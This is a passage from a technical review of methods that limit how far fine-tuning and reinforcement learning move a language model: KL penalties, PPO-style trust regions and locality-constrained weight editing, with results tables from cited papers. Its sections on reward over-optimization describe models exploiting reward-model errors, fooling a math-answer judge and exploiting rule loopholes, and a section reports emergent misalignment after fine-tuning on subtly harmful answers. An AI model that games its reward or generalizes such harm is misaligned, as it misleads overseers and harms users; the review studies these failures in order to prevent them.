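The size of the penalty also depends on response length, because the divergences of the tokens add up. Suppose a response of 10,000 tokens averages 0.01 nats per token. With β = 0.1, a penalty on the total would subtract 10 from the reward, far more than a reward of 1 could offset. A penalty on the average per token would subtract only 0.001. Much of the apparent disagreement between projects about the right β may come from such differences in how they calculate the penalty.

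### Which prompts count

A KL penalty directly restrains a model only on the prompts used to compute it. The simplest choice is the new task's prompts, which require no extra data. Reinforcement learning normally applies its penalty on these prompts, and Shenfeld and colleagues also used them to measure the KL that best predicted forgetting. But the experimenter wants the model's outputs to change on these prompts, so the penalty works directly against the training.

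Using prompts from old tasks avoids much of that conflict. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a bound showing that a small update raises the loss on an old task by at most a constant times the KL on that task's prompts. The bound holds only when the old task's loss is near its minimum. Otherwise, a small update changes the loss in proportion to the update's size, while KL grows only with the square of that size.

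They control this KL without adding a penalty. After each task, they have the model answer some old prompts and add its best answers to the training data for the next task. Training on samples from an earlier model lowers the forward KL from that model, though here the target is a filtered version of the earlier model because they keep only the best answers.

On a sequence of eight tasks, plain fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered scores on earlier tasks by 13.9 points on average. Replaying original answers equal to 1% of the new data reduced the drop to 4.3 points, and replaying the model's own answers reduced it to 2.3. A rival method with an explicit KL term had a drop of only 1.0 point, but its average score across all tasks was about 4 points lower. Most of that gap came from one task, summarizing meetings, so the gap is weak evidence that explicit penalties generally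 prevent learning.

Computing the KL penalty on general text or a broad mix of requests can protect abilities that nobody thought to list. But any one ability makes up a small part of the average, so its protection is diluted.

### Reward over-optimization

KL limits are also useful when the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Its predictions contain errors, and optimizing hard against it produces responses that exploit them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this exploitation depends on KL. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimized GPT-3 models against these proxies.

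The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the reverse KL, and a and b for fitted constants, the gold reward followed

- d · (a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling
- d · (a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance, which means four times the KL.

In these experiments, runs with a KL penalty had no better gold reward at any given KL than runs without one. The penalty only made them stop earlier on the same curve, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n. Picking the best of n responses gives a divergence of only ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, or 5.9 nats for 1,000 responses. Methods differ in how much they gain for the same KL, and Gao and colleagues concluded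 that KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same problem in methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much KL a given amount of preference data can support. In their simplified model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain is at most

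σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Here K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more KL can't raise this limit. Ten times as much data adds at most about 2.3 nats to the useful budget.

The tests of how gains depend on data used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain closely followed the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, plain ln M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the finding that returns from more data shrink rapidly. Because the tests used best-of-n sampling and reweighted samples from a fixed model, the KL limits don't carry over directly to reinforcement learning, which tends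 to use KL less efficiently.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact formula that reduces to σ·√(2·KL) if the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution. The square-root relation between KL and reward therefore holds as a special case, although they present their formula as disproving it. They also prove that the gap between optimizing the true reward and optimizing a proxy grows as the proxy's error increases and as β falls.

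A small β thus makes reward hacking worse, but a larger one doesn't favor honest solutions over loopholes. If an honest solution and a loophole earn the same reward, the optimal policy multiplies their original probabilities by the same factor. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), where models searched systems of rules for loopholes, a KL penalty changed their behavior only marginally. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead steers training toward regions where small weight changes have less effect and the reward model tends to be more accurate. This method outperformed a KL penalty in several experiments, including one where models learned to fool a judge of math answers.

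### Keeping narrow training from spreading

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A KL penalty should in principle help prevent this, because a broad change in behavior increases the KL divergence from the original model more than the narrow task requires.

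Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. They added a KL penalty, computed on the training examples, to the ordinary loss. A judge model then scored answers to general questions and to new questions on the training subject. The researchers counted harmful answers within the subject as successful learning, since a company that lets customers fine-tune its models wants the customer's task to work. The table gives the percentages for the smaller model after medical training.

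| Training | Harmful general answers | Incoherent general answers | Harmful medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 19.8% | 11.2% | 51.7% |
| Penalty weight 0.01 | 15.4% | 4.3% | 53.4% |
| Penalty weight 0.03 | 10.3% | 2.9% | 52.5% |
| Penalty weight 0.1 | 1.6% | 0.5% | 35.8% |
| Penalty weight 0.3 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 6.6% |
| Penalty weight 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Extra general data (50%) | 0.6% | 14.5% | 53.3% |

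The chosen weight of 0.1 cut harmful general answers by 90% to 92% on the four subjects. It also made the model learn the narrow behavior less well, especially for law, where harmful answers within the subject fell from 23% to 9%.

For the last row of the table, the training data also included general requests with the original model's own answers, one for every two medical examples. Training on those answers lowers the forward KL on general requests, so it works much like a KL penalty applied to different prompts. This nearly eliminated the broad harm and left the narrow learning intact, although the answers were no more coherent than without protection. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern held for all four subjects. This suggests that much of the penalty's drawback comes from which prompts it is applied to.

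The penalty blocked learning on one harmless task but not on another. The first task redefined arithmetic symbols, for instance by making a plus sign mean multiplication. Accuracy on its three versions reached 30% to 38% without a penalty, but with a penalty weight of 0.1 it stayed at 0% or 1%, about the same as before training. The second task was answering questions in Faroese, which the original model also failed completely. Accuracy there was 45% with the penalty and 42% without it. The penalty probably didn't block learning in Faroese because the answers appear in the accompanying passage, so the model only has to copy them. In the redefined arithmetic, it has to move away from answers to which it gives nearly all the probability.

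In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, scores fell more gradually as the KL penalty increased. Without a penalty, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66% to 91%. It reached 88% with a β of 0.1 and 78% with 0.3, but with 1.0 it fell below its starting score, to 61%.

Stopping early is a simpler alternative. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that, on average, 93% of the learning on the narrow task happened before broad misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, an earlier checkpoint had no misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. Stopping early requires frequent tests for misbehavior, whereas a penalty works without knowing what kind to expect. A third option is to vary the penalty over time. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a penalty that decays during training to stop a model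 from picking up hidden traits from apparently unrelated data while it still learns the task.

The protection may not last, since Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little further training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread. Measurements of the effect are also easily distorted. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length explained most of the apparent success of using a few good examples to correct misaligned models almost immediately. A penalty that changes the length of answers could therefore look more protective than it is.

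### Why some reasoning training drops the penalty

Many projects that train models to reason through long problems have removed the KL term. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe, argues that the restriction is unnecessary because such a model's outputs can move far from where they started. It also replaces the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer, so the model cannot exploit errors in a learned reward.

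An accurate reward reduces the danger of reward hacking, but a model can still forget other skills while it gets better at mathematics, and the penalty is also meant to prevent that. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collects mixed results on the penalty. Open-Reasoner-Zero found that it limited the growth of response length. Skywork-OR1 found that it kept the model so close to its starting point that scores on a mathematics competition stopped improving. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept the penalty and still reported large gains.

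In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA defended a very small penalty, with a β of 0.0001. They argue that dropping the penalty suits models that haven't been fine-tuned, whereas theirs could already write coherent reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, because Skywork-OR1 found the penalty harmful when starting from a similar fine-tuned model. The size of β may matter more. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) also reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty and that a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. Shah and colleagues found that a penalty could stabilize training on outputs from outdated versions of the model, which is common in large runs.

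Even a small penalty can come to dominate the training objective as the model moves away from a fixed reference. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model whenever progress stalled or scores fell. This restored progress, but after a reset the penalty no longer limits the model's total distance from the original. It then works more like a trust region, and protecting the base model's other abilities requires a separate check.

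### Rare changes and wanted changes

A low average KL can hide a rare but serious change. If the probability of a harmful response to some prompt rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, the response becomes 10,000 times as likely, but the reverse KL for that prompt is only about 0.08 nats and the forward KL about 0.01. If one prompt in 1,000 changes this way, the average reverse KL over all prompts rises by less than 0.0001 nats. Gao and colleagues also warned that a very small but well-aimed change could alter behavior substantially while keeping the KL small.

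A KL limit does give some guarantee for each prompt. If the divergence on a prompt is K nats, the probability of any set of responses can change by at most √(K/2), by Pinsker's inequality. For 0.08 nats, that is 20 percentage points. Guaranteeing a change of at most one point would take a limit of 0.0002 nats per response, which would keep most training from changing the model much at all. It is more practical to track the largest divergence on individual prompts, including dangerous requests.

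Training can also target rare bad outputs directly. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) presents a method that made bad outputs rarer than a rival method did, at a similar average return (reward minus the KL penalty). Near the optimum, however, making bad outputs even rarer lowers the return.

The opposite complaint is that a penalty also blocks wanted changes, as in the redefined arithmetic. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) argues that token-by-token penalties restrict a model more than necessary. It instead uses a less rigid limit on how the responses as a whole shift in the reward model's internal representation.

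Another approach is to get more learning from the same KL divergence. In *InfoSFT*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) asked which tokens in expert examples teach the most under a fixed KL limit. Their rule gives the largest weights to tokens of intermediate probability. With the default setting, a token with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 1.29, one at 0.01 gets 0.07 and one at 0.95 gets none. On science questions, this produced a better trade-off between learning new material and keeping old abilities than ordinary fine-tuning did. But the rule gives almost no weight to the tokens that would teach the least familiar behavior, so it helps most when the model already assigns moderate probability to the desired behavior.

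## Trust regions limit each training step

A trust region limits how far the model can move in each training step, whereas a KL penalty limits its total distance from the base model. Reinforcement learning computes each update from data generated by the current model. Those data give little information about a very different model, so a large step can fail even when the reward is exactly right.

### Why large steps fail

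The training software samples responses, scores them and estimates which changes in token probabilities would raise the average reward. The estimate treats each token separately, as if changing one left the rest of the response unchanged. This assumption is nearly true for small changes.

Suppose a model writes two sentences and includes a safety warning in each with a probability of 20%. The reward is 1 if the answer contains exactly one warning, so the average reward is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The estimated gain is 1.2 times the increase in probability. For an increase to 30%, the estimated gain is 0.12 and the actual gain is 0.10. For an increase to 90%, the estimated gain is 0.84, but the average reward would fall by 0.14 because most answers would contain two warnings.

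Two common practices make the problem worse. Developers save time by using each batch of responses for several updates, so the later updates rely on responses from an older version of the model. They also use separate software for generation and training, and small numerical differences between the two produce slightly different probabilities from the same weights. The natural reference point for a trust region is therefore the model that generated the responses.

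### The TRPO guarantee

In 2015, John Schulman and colleagues introduced trust region policy optimization, or TRPO, which maximizes the estimated gain subject to a limit on the divergence between the old and new models. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, adapt its guarantee to language models:

true gain ≥ estimated gain − 2ξT(T − 1)·D²

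Here ξ is the largest possible reward in absolute value, T is the maximum response length in tokens, and D is the largest total variation between the old and new next-token distributions at any point. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. It is 0.2 in the earlier three-token example, where the probabilities moved from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

As a step shrinks, the estimated gain falls in proportion to its size and the penalty falls with its square, so a small enough step in a good direction is certain to raise the average reward. For long responses, that step has to be tiny. With rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of 1,000 tokens, a D of 0.0001 gives a penalty of 0.02. A D of 0.001 gives a penalty of 2.0, which is more than any update could gain. Current methods allow shifts of about 0.15 at a single token, which would make the penalty about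 45,000. The theorem explains why smaller steps are safer, but its guarantee doesn't cover steps as large as those developers allow.

### Clipping in PPO

Enforcing TRPO's limit requires information about the curvature of the objective, which is too expensive to compute for large models. In 2017, Schulman and colleagues replaced it with a cheap test in proximal policy optimization, or PPO. For each sampled token, the software divides the new probability by the old one to get a ratio r, and then maximizes

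min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ).

A is the advantage, which is how much better the response scored than expected. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer endpoint, and ε is typically 0.2. GRPO uses the same clipping, but its expected score is the average score of several responses to the same prompt.

Suppose a token's old probability was 0.4 and its response had an advantage of 1. At a new probability of 0.44, the ratio and the objective are both 1.1. The objective reaches 1.2 at 0.48 and stays there, so raising the probability further brings no benefit. If the advantage were −1, lowering the probability below 0.32 would bring no benefit. Clipping never blocks a change back toward the old probability.

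A token's probability can still move past PPO's limit, because updates for other tokens change the same weights. PPO then has no term that pulls it back.

### The case against clipping

Total variation is half the average of |r − 1| over the tokens the old model would sample, but PPO checks |r − 1| only for the one token it sampled. Qi and colleagues argue that this single-token check is a poor substitute for total variation when the vocabulary is large, because the ratio depends heavily on the token's original probability. If a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100 and PPO blocks any further rise, although less than 0.1% of the total probability has moved. Yet PPO allows a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, where the ratio is 0.81, even though this moves 19% of the total.

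The evidence that clipping holds back rare tokens is fairly direct. When Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, most of the tokens that GRPO clipped had probabilities below 0.15. In a larger model, the most frequently clipped tokens included numbers, mathematical symbols and words that steer the reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Since". Removing the clip for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 made learning substantially faster. Removing only the upper limit helped little, and removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but the outputs then lost variety and the reward fell.

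The claim that clipping gives common tokens too much freedom has weaker support. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should approach a perfect score. Methods with no trust region collapsed even at a very low learning rate, which shows that some limit is needed. The researchers then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent collapse. They found it was enough to block updates that lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5 in a response with a negative advantage, though these made up at most 0.5% of all updates. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. But a token whose probability falls by more than 0.5 has lost more than half of it, so its ratio is below 0.5. PPO's ordinary lower limit would have blocked those updates too, so the experiment doesn't show that clipping is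 the wrong limit.

The reference point was just as important. Many open-source training programs recompute the old probabilities with the training software and use them to calculate the ratio. Qi and colleagues' stable method collapsed when they made only this change.

### Measuring the shift in probability

DPPO, the proposed replacement for clipping, blocks an update if the divergence already exceeds a threshold and the update would move the token's probability further from its old value. Computing the full divergence for every token takes too much memory, so the standard version uses the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. This can understate the total variation. In the three-token example, it would give 0.1 if the model had sampled token B, while the true value is 0.2. Like clipping, this version tests only the sampled token, but it measures changes to rare and common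 tokens on the same scale. A version that tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a limit on the whole distribution's divergence and calculates the highest and lowest probability each token could have within that limit. The table shows how far a token's probability can rise under three rules before each rule blocks further increases.

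| Old probability | PPO, ε = 0.2 | Absolute change of 0.15 | KL(old‖new) of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0012 | 0.151 | 0.054 |
| 0.08 | 0.096 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Li and colleagues tested the KL version on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Average scores on three sets of competition mathematics problems were 2.4 to 4.4 points higher than with symmetric clipping. They were only 0.8 to 3.1 points higher than with DAPO's upper limit of 1.28, which was widened to let the probabilities of rare tokens rise further. When Li and colleagues loosened BandPO's limits on common tokens to match DAPO's, the averages fell by 0.2 to 1.5 points. This is better evidence that fixed clipping restricts common tokens too little, although the effect is small.

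*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve combinations of a divergence and a method for estimating it on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics competitions and four coding benchmarks.

| Rule | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.2% | 28.3% |
| Ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 | 27.7% | 52.4% |
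| Ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 | 34.6% | 54.3% |
| DPPO's absolute change | 39.0% | 53.8% |
| KL term weighted by old probability | 41.5% | 59.7% |

The best rule beat ordinary clipping by almost 14 points in mathematics, but raising clipping's upper limit from 1.2 to 1.25 was enough to get half of that gain. In code, DPPO did slightly worse than clipping with the higher limit. The ranking of the more elaborate rules probably depends on the task.

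DPPO's advantage in stability is more consistent. Qi and colleagues ran five larger experiments, four of them on Qwen models with 30 billion parameters. DPPO remained stable in all five. GRPO collapsed in one, and CISPO, which keeps the updates that clipping would discard, collapsed in another.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, found more mixed results. Training without any trust region lost accuracy partway through in three of six settings, with accuracy falling from 25% to 17% in the worst case. It did well in some of the other settings, where adding a ratio-based limit made the results worse. Their own method, DRPO, replaces DPPO's sudden cutoff with a smooth penalty. The update to a token's probability weakens as that probability approaches the boundary and reverses beyond it. DRPO matched or beat the best alternative in all six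 settings. A variant that applied the penalty only outside the boundary did about as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from pulling tokens back toward the boundary.

### Limits that vary by position or by response

A change in a token's probability matters more near the beginning of a response, because more tokens depend on it. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that a shift contributes to the possible error in proportion to the number of tokens still to come. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a shift at token 100 contributes nine times as much as an equal shift at token 900.

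Their method, CPPO, sets a stricter limit on early tokens. With their usual settings, the allowed total variation rises from 0.15 at the first token to about 0.19 at the last. CPPO also keeps a running total of the shifts and tightens the limit when their weighted average gets too high. The table gives average accuracy on three years of AIME, a high-school math competition. The GRPO runs used DAPO's wider upper limit.

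| Qwen3 model | GRPO | DPPO | CPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, already post-trained | 27.9% | 28.2% | 31.9% |
| 1.7B, pretrained only | 8.9% | 10.9% | 12.8% |
| 8B, pretrained only | 24.0% | 28.9% | 31.1% |
| 30B, pretrained only | 38.2% | 49.2% | 54.8% |

DPPO and CPPO used the same measure of divergence and the same basic threshold, so the comparison isolates the effect of how the limit is spread over the response. Randomly shuffling the position-based limits lowered the scores, which suggests that the order itself helps. However, each figure is the best score a run reached on these tests during a fixed training period, so the table gives little evidence of how well the run maintained its performance afterward.

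*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varies the limit between responses instead. Correct responses get a wider upper limit when they are rarer, on the reasoning that a rare success contains more to learn from. If only one of eight responses to a problem is correct, it gets the widest limit, for example 1.28. If four are correct, each gets about 1.25. With this method, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 17.9% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 16.2% under a fixed limit of the same maximum width, but its average over six benchmarks was only 0.2 points higher.

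### Small steps can still add up

All of these limits reset with each batch of responses. Even CPPO's running total covers only a single response. A model can therefore stay within the limit at every step and still end up far from the base model.

How far depends on whether the steps agree. For small changes, KL is approximately half the average of (r − 1)², an approximation that Cai and colleagues derive for a whole family of divergences. KL then behaves like the square of a distance. If n steps each have a divergence of k, and c is the average cosine between their directions, the total is

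n·k·(1 + (n − 1)·c).

Thirty steps of 0.0001 nats each total 0.003 nats if their directions are unrelated (c = 0), and 0.09 nats, thirty times as much, if they all point the same way (c = 1). An average cosine c of just 0.1 gives 0.012 nats. Steps that reverse one another can cancel almost completely. To guarantee a total below 0.003 nats whatever the directions, each step would have to stay below about 0.000003 nats.

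Real training runs are longer. The mathematics runs by Cai and colleagues lasted 400 steps, counting each batch of responses as one step. At 0.0001 nats per step, the total would be 0.04 nats if the steps went in unrelated directions. If they all went in the same direction, the formula would give 16 nats, far outside the range where the approximation holds. Steps toward the same reward probably go in somewhat similar directions, so 0.04 nats is likely an underestimate.

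An experiment by Qi and colleagues shows why total drift matters. They used DPPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against a learned reward model. After 150 steps, its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests, had risen from 59.4% to 80.9%. Between steps 150 and 450, the learned reward rose from 51 to 70 but AlpacaEval scores fell, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking. The trust region kept training stable but did not prevent the decline.

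A penalty on distance from the base model could restrain this kind of drift, and developers can use it together with a trust region. Cai et al. and Jia et al. trained without a KL penalty, so nothing in their objectives limited the total distance from the base model.

### No measurement of damage elsewhere

The main experiments in these six papers don't establish whether trust regions protect abilities outside the trained task. They mostly measure accuracy on mathematics and code after training on the same subjects. A collapse in those scores is damage, but a model could also lose other abilities while those scores steadily rise.

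Jia and colleagues come closest to testing this. They trained models on mathematics, then used IFEval to measure how well the models followed exact instructions. Scores ranged from 11.4% to 22.2% across eight methods on the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, and from 54.1% to 56.4% across six methods on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Their own method scored highest on the first model and tied for highest on the second. But they give no IFEval score for either model before training, so we can compare the methods but can't tell whether any of them caused forgetting.

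To test whether a tighter trust region reduces forgetting, researchers would need training runs that differ only in the step limit. They would need to compare the models at the same reward and measure their scores on unrelated tasks before and after training. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own outputs, which may reduce forgetting regardless of step size, so low forgetting in a single run wouldn't show that the trust region was responsible.

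## Locality constraints limit where the change acts

A locality constraint limits which inputs a change affects, but lets the change be as large as necessary on those inputs. Steering coefficients, KL penalties and trust regions instead limit how much the model changes. Under a locality constraint, a change large enough to ruin a model's arithmetic won't do so if it is never applied to arithmetic problems. Researchers have applied this idea to weights, by computing edits that leave the model's behavior on other inputs unchanged, and to activations, by adding a steering vector only to some inputs or tokens.

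### Weights as a key-value store

Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward block with two main weight matrices. The first helps turn the current activation into a long vector, the key k. The second, W, turns the key into a value v = Wk, which the layer adds to the activation. Under this interpretation, the key computed at the last token of "United States" identifies the subject, and the value carries the model's stored information about it. Locate-and-edit methods find the layers that matter most for a fact and change only W in those layers.

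An edit takes two steps. Gradient descent first finds a value, v_new, that makes the model give the new answer. A formula then changes W so that the edited key k* produces v_new while the values of other keys move as little as possible. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, write this as a least-squares problem: minimize the average of ‖W′k − Wk‖² over keys from ordinary text, subject to W′k* = v_new. The solution is

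ΔW = (v_new − v_old) · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*),

where v_old is the value before the edit and C is the average of kkᵀ over the ordinary keys. The update has rank 1, and C⁻¹ turns it away from directions that ordinary keys use heavily.

Suppose each key had only two numbers, which vary independently around zero and have average squares of 9 and 1. To edit the key (1, 1), the formula adds 0.1 times any key's first number to 0.9 times its second, and moves that key's value by this fraction of the wanted change. The edited key gets the full change. An ordinary key of (3, 0) gets 30% of it, but would get 150% if the formula ignored C.

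ROME, the 2022 method that began this line of work, enforces the new fact exactly. Its successor MEMIT can insert thousands of facts at once by minimizing a weighted sum of the errors on new and preserved keys. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that raising the weight on preserved keys toward infinity gives null-space projection, the method behind AlphaEdit. The update can then act only in directions perpendicular to every preserved key, so its effect on those keys is exactly zero.

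If every preserved key in the example had the form (c, 0), the update would depend only on a key's second number. The output for (3, 0) wouldn't change, and (1, 1) would still get the full change. But nobody could edit a fact whose key was (2, 0). A large enough sample of preserved keys would cover every direction and make any edit impossible, so exact protection works only for a limited set of directions.

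### Scoring an edit

Researchers usually give an edit three scores. Suppose a developer edits a model to say that the Louvre is in Rome. Efficacy measures whether the model answers "Rome" to the edited prompt, and generalization measures whether it still does when the question is reworded. Locality measures whether other answers stay the same, such as the location of the Musée d'Orsay. Some papers call efficacy "reliability" or "success rate", and locality "specificity".

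Locality scores depend heavily on the test questions, and papers also score the answers differently, so results from different papers are hard to compare. CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false edits, uses questions about facts close to the edited one, while ZsRE, a set of question-and-answer edits, uses mostly unrelated questions. Some papers check whether the edited model keeps its original answer. Others check whether its answer is correct, and by that measure even the base model scores below 100%.

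A method can also score perfectly on locality by rarely changing the model's behavior. GRACE leaves the weights frozen and stores each edit in an external memory, which it uses when an activation is close enough to a stored key. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) tested GRACE on Llama 3.1 8B and reported a locality of 1.00 and a reliability of 0.99 after 1,000 edits, but a generalization of 0.05. The edits worked on the particular prompts they were made for, but almost never when the same question was reworded.

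### Why edits that pass one at a time fail in sequence

A single edit usually does little damage. After a few hundred or a few thousand, the model can lose the edited facts along with its general language ability. Liu, Zhu and colleagues trace this to a feedback loop between the length of the values and the size of W. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix, the Frobenius norm changes with each edit according to

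‖W_n‖² = ‖W_{n−1}‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k*‖².

The optimized value tends to be longer than the one it replaces, so writing it makes W larger. A larger W also produces longer values for other keys. The next edit starts from one of these longer values and replaces it with an even longer one, which makes W larger again.

They found that the squared lengths of old and new values both grew roughly in proportion to ‖W‖², with a steeper slope for the new ones, so each edit multiplies ‖W‖² by a roughly constant factor above 1. If that factor were 1.002, ‖W‖² would double about every 350 edits and be 54 times as large after 2,000. When they used MEMIT to edit Llama 3 and GPT-J, an older open model, the logarithm of the norm did rise in nearly a straight line. Activations at the edited layer also moved far from their original range, which probably explains why unrelated abilities fail too.

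The locality constraint doesn't stop this, because each edit compares the new W only with the W just before it. Trust regions have the same weakness when they reset with every batch. Limits on the size of each update may not help either, because a rule that let each new value be 1% longer than the old one would still allow exponential growth.

Norm anchoring fixes this with one line of code. Before the real edits, the software makes some trial edits on the base model and records the typical length τ of their new values, v_new. It then rescales every later v_new to length τ without changing its direction. If W grows, the old values become longer than τ, and replacing them makes W smaller.

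The table gives results for Llama 3 8B after 20,877 edits from CounterFact or 19,086 from ZsRE, made one at a time.

| | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact locality | ZsRE efficacy | ZsRE locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7% | 9% | 90% | 36% | 32% |
| MEMIT | 51% | 51% | 49% | 1% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 66% | 59% | 50% | 22% | 2% |
| Norm anchoring | 98% | 83% | 60% | 93% | 32% |

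CounterFact's usual scoring compares the probabilities the model assigns to two answers, and a broken model ranks them correctly about half the time, so MEMIT's scores near 50% don't indicate partial success. MEMIT's ZsRE scores show the collapse more clearly.

Norm anchoring doesn't appear to work by weakening each edit. On 1,000 separate edits, it left MEMIT's efficacy unchanged and raised AlphaEdit's by 1 point, though MEMIT's generalization fell by 2.8 points among the quarter of edits that the anchor shortened most. Norm growth can't fully explain collapse, though. The anchor delayed MEMIT's collapse only from 400 edits to 1,500, but it delayed AlphaEdit's from 4,000 to more than 21,000. Long sequences of edits seem to need both a stable norm and some protection for old keys.

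Earlier accounts focused on other properties of the edited matrix. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) pointed to the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, which rose rapidly with more edits. It proposed PRUNE, which shrinks the large singular values of the accumulated update. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tracked the L1 norm, a measure of the absolute size of the entries. On GPT2-XL, this norm rose by 317% under ROME and 61% under MEMIT, compared with at most 0.27% under ordinary fine-tuning. The norm-feedback loop could explain both patterns. In the later tests, PRUNE collapsed after 400 edits, no later than plain MEMIT.

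### How fast the weights can grow

Liu, Liu and colleagues derived upper bounds on the Frobenius norm after t edits. The bounds depend on what the editor remembers.

If each edit ignores the earlier ones, every update can be as large as the first, so the bound on the total change after t edits grows in proportion to t. If the editor adds the keys of earlier edits to the preserved set, the bound grows only with the logarithm of t. By the t-th edit, the preserved set has grown roughly in proportion to t, so the new update can be at most some constant divided by t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t is at most 1 + ln t, which is about 10 after 10,000 edits.

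Their own method updates the weights to match the result of calculating all the edits so far jointly. The joint calculation divides a sum over t edits by a quantity that also grows with t, so the bound stays constant. The software needs to store only a running matrix of fixed size, not the full list of old keys. The match with joint editing is exact for one layer, but not for methods in which changes to early layers alter the keys of later ones.

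These bounds assume a fixed limit on the length of the keys and on the change in value that each edit requires. They do not contradict the exponential growth in the feedback loop, because the required change grows with W in that loop. Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail near collapse. Their method avoids the problem by taking keys and required changes from the original weights, so it uses the base model as a fixed reference, as norm anchoring does.

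The experiments made 10,000 edits on each of four models, and the results broadly followed the predicted order. Editors with no memory usually degraded within a few hundred edits. Those that preserved earlier keys lasted for thousands, though one version of MEMIT collapsed at around 6,000 as its norm rose sharply. The joint-equivalent version of MEMIT still worked after all 10,000. The table shows how this version's scores changed between the 1,000th and the 10,000th CounterFact edit on Qwen3 8B.

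| | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| Generalization | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Locality | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| MMLU | 72.5% | 70.5% |
| Norm of the first edited layer | 170 | 212 |

The norm was still rising at the end, though more slowly, so a constant bound doesn't mean the weights stop moving. Locality, already low, fell by more than a fifth, while MMLU fell by only 2 points, so a general benchmark would have missed most of that damage.

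### Locality erodes before the collapse

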